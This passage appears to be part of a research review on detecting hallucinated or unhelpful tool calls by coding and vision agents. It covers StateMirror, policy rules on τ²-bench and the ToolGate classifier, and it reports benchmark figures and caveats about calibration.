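Their detector, StateMirror, uses fixed rules and no language model. Suppose an agent wants to run a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror handles the call in four steps:

1. It puts the call into a standard form and reads the source code of any script the call would run.
2. It lists the conditions the call depends on. Here, a package named `dvc` must exist, and it must contain something named `DVC`.
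3. It checks each condition by reading the workspace, without running the script. The package exists, but it contains no `DVC`.
4. It returns a warning that names the false condition.

If StateMirror can't settle a condition, it lets the call through. Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs of four coding agents, of which 1,401 were hallucinated. They gave the same calls to three language models, along with a summary of the repository and earlier edits:

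| Detector | Hallucinated calls caught | Other calls wrongly flagged | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72% | 6% | 0.0015 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53% | 30% | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54% | 39% | 14.5 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 17% | 16.8 seconds |

StateMirror raised 64 false alarms, so 94% of its warnings were correct. The comparison favours it because it could inspect the files, while the language models had only a summary. A model that could list a folder's contents might do much better.

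These test calls came from a search for error messages, so they aren't typical of the calls an agent makes. A live test on 385 tasks gives a better idea of false alarms in ordinary use. StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls failed as soon as they ran. The live test did not count missed errors. StateMirror caught only 53% of the hallucinated calls from resolved runs, largely because many depended on values or temporary files that exist only while a program is running.

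### When preventing a faulty call changes the outcome

For the comparison runs, Shan and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model than those in the original recordings. StateMirror issued a usable warning in 79 of 475 runs. The researchers replayed each of those 79 runs up to the flagged call, blocked the call, and showed the agent the warning. Average time fell 15.8% and token use fell 11.8% compared with the original runs. Averaged over all 475 runs, this saves about 16,000 tokens per run.

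The number of bugs fixed was the same with and without the warnings, at 48 of 79. In this test, the faulty calls wasted time but had no detectable effect on overall success. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the paper doesn't report whether the same 48 bugs were fixed both times.

An agent can often recover from a missing file because it gets an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Checking a call before execution should therefore matter more when a wrong call would run without an error message.

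*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines faulty calls on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the cancellation function will cancel a booking even when the airline's written policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool error. The researchers added four rules that read the database before each change and rejected calls that broke the policy. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with new random seeds. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

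A fixed rule can still be wrong. In a wider audit, the cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the reference solutions, but the baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of which did. The rules also did not improve results on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the functions already enforce most of the policy.

### Calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one

A call can also be harmful when the tool returns bad information. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-30B, could use six tools, including one that reads text in an image and one that locates objects. Just before and just after each call, the researchers made the model choose an answer from what it had seen so far. They counted a call as helpful if the answer went from wrong to right, and harmful if it went from right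 to wrong.

Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% were helpful, 9.9% were harmful, and 78.3% had no immediate effect. These figures measure the benefit of a single call, whereas the earlier definition of tool need compares whole answers with and without a tool. The question and the history are the same before and after the call, so a hard question can't by itself explain a change from right to wrong. The method misses delayed benefits, such as when cropping an image can change nothing at first but make the next call succeed.

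To see why calls did harm, Liu and colleagues had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the images. In 309 cases, the output was wrong but the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of the sample.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. The researchers chose images known to contain an object and inserted a false message that the detector had not found it. The model then gave an average probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 after a correct message. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the 0.142 average only to 0.461. The calls were reasonable, so checking their arguments would have found nothing wrong.

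### Skipping calls that are unlikely to help

ToolGate is a small classifier that scores each proposed call to decide whether it should run. Its input includes the text of the run so far, the proposed call and a few simple features such as the type of tool, but not the image. In its training data, a call counted as worth running only if it turned a wrong answer right and the agent's final answer was also right. If the score is below 0.5, the software skips the call and the agent continues.

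| Model | Classifier's training data | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No classifier | 2.73 | 70.83% |
| | Same benchmarks as the test | 1.02 | 72.48% |
| | Same benchmarks, tool type only | 1.34 | 72.14% |
| | Different questions | 1.00 | 71.15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No classifier | 1.34 | 75.22% |
| | Different questions | 0.20 | 75.30% |

The classifier cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 while accuracy rose by 1.65 percentage points, but overlap between the training data and the test questions probably inflated the gain. On four of the five benchmarks, the training data contained about as many runs as there were test questions, so it probably included earlier runs on the same questions. When the classifier was trained on different questions, accuracy hardly changed. It is safer to conclude that the classifier removed most calls with little or no loss of accuracy.

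Much of the gain may come from using fewer tools. A classifier that knew only the type of tool did almost as well as the full version. When Liu and colleagues raised the full version's threshold to 0.7, the smaller model made 0.31 calls per question and still scored 71.47%, slightly above its accuracy with unrestricted calls. The model could not reliably judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile. Prompting it to do so raised the number of calls to 5.88 and cut accuracy to 60.0%.

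### What a check can't tell, and what a score can't guarantee

Neither study tests calibration. StateMirror gives a yes-or-no verdict without a probability. ToolGate scores each call between 0 and 1 on whether it will help, which is different from whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues report only how well these scores rank calls, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.67. The scores are also too high to be read as probabilities. Only 5.5% of the calls in the main training set counted as worth running, but the training method gave them as much total weight as all the others. If the classifier is otherwise accurate, a call that scores 0.5 therefore has roughly a 5.5% chance of helping.

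Database checks and confidence scores catch different mistakes. If the shop's model invents an order number, a database lookup shows whether the order exists, however confident the model was. But a $90 refund for the cracked kettle would pass every database check, because the order exists, belongs to the customer and cost $90. Only her message shows that she wanted $38. A confidence score might catch this error, but it might also be high for the wrong amount.

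The shop can use both, running the check first because it is fast and takes little compute. It must then set the confidence threshold using only calls that pass the check. Suppose 20 of 100 calls are wrong, and the check removes 12 of the wrong ones and none of the others. Of the remaining 88 calls, 80 are correct, or 91%. A score calibrated on all 100 calls may be too low on average for these 88. It may also be worse at ranking the remaining errors below the correct calls, since the check has already removed the errors that are easiest to verify.
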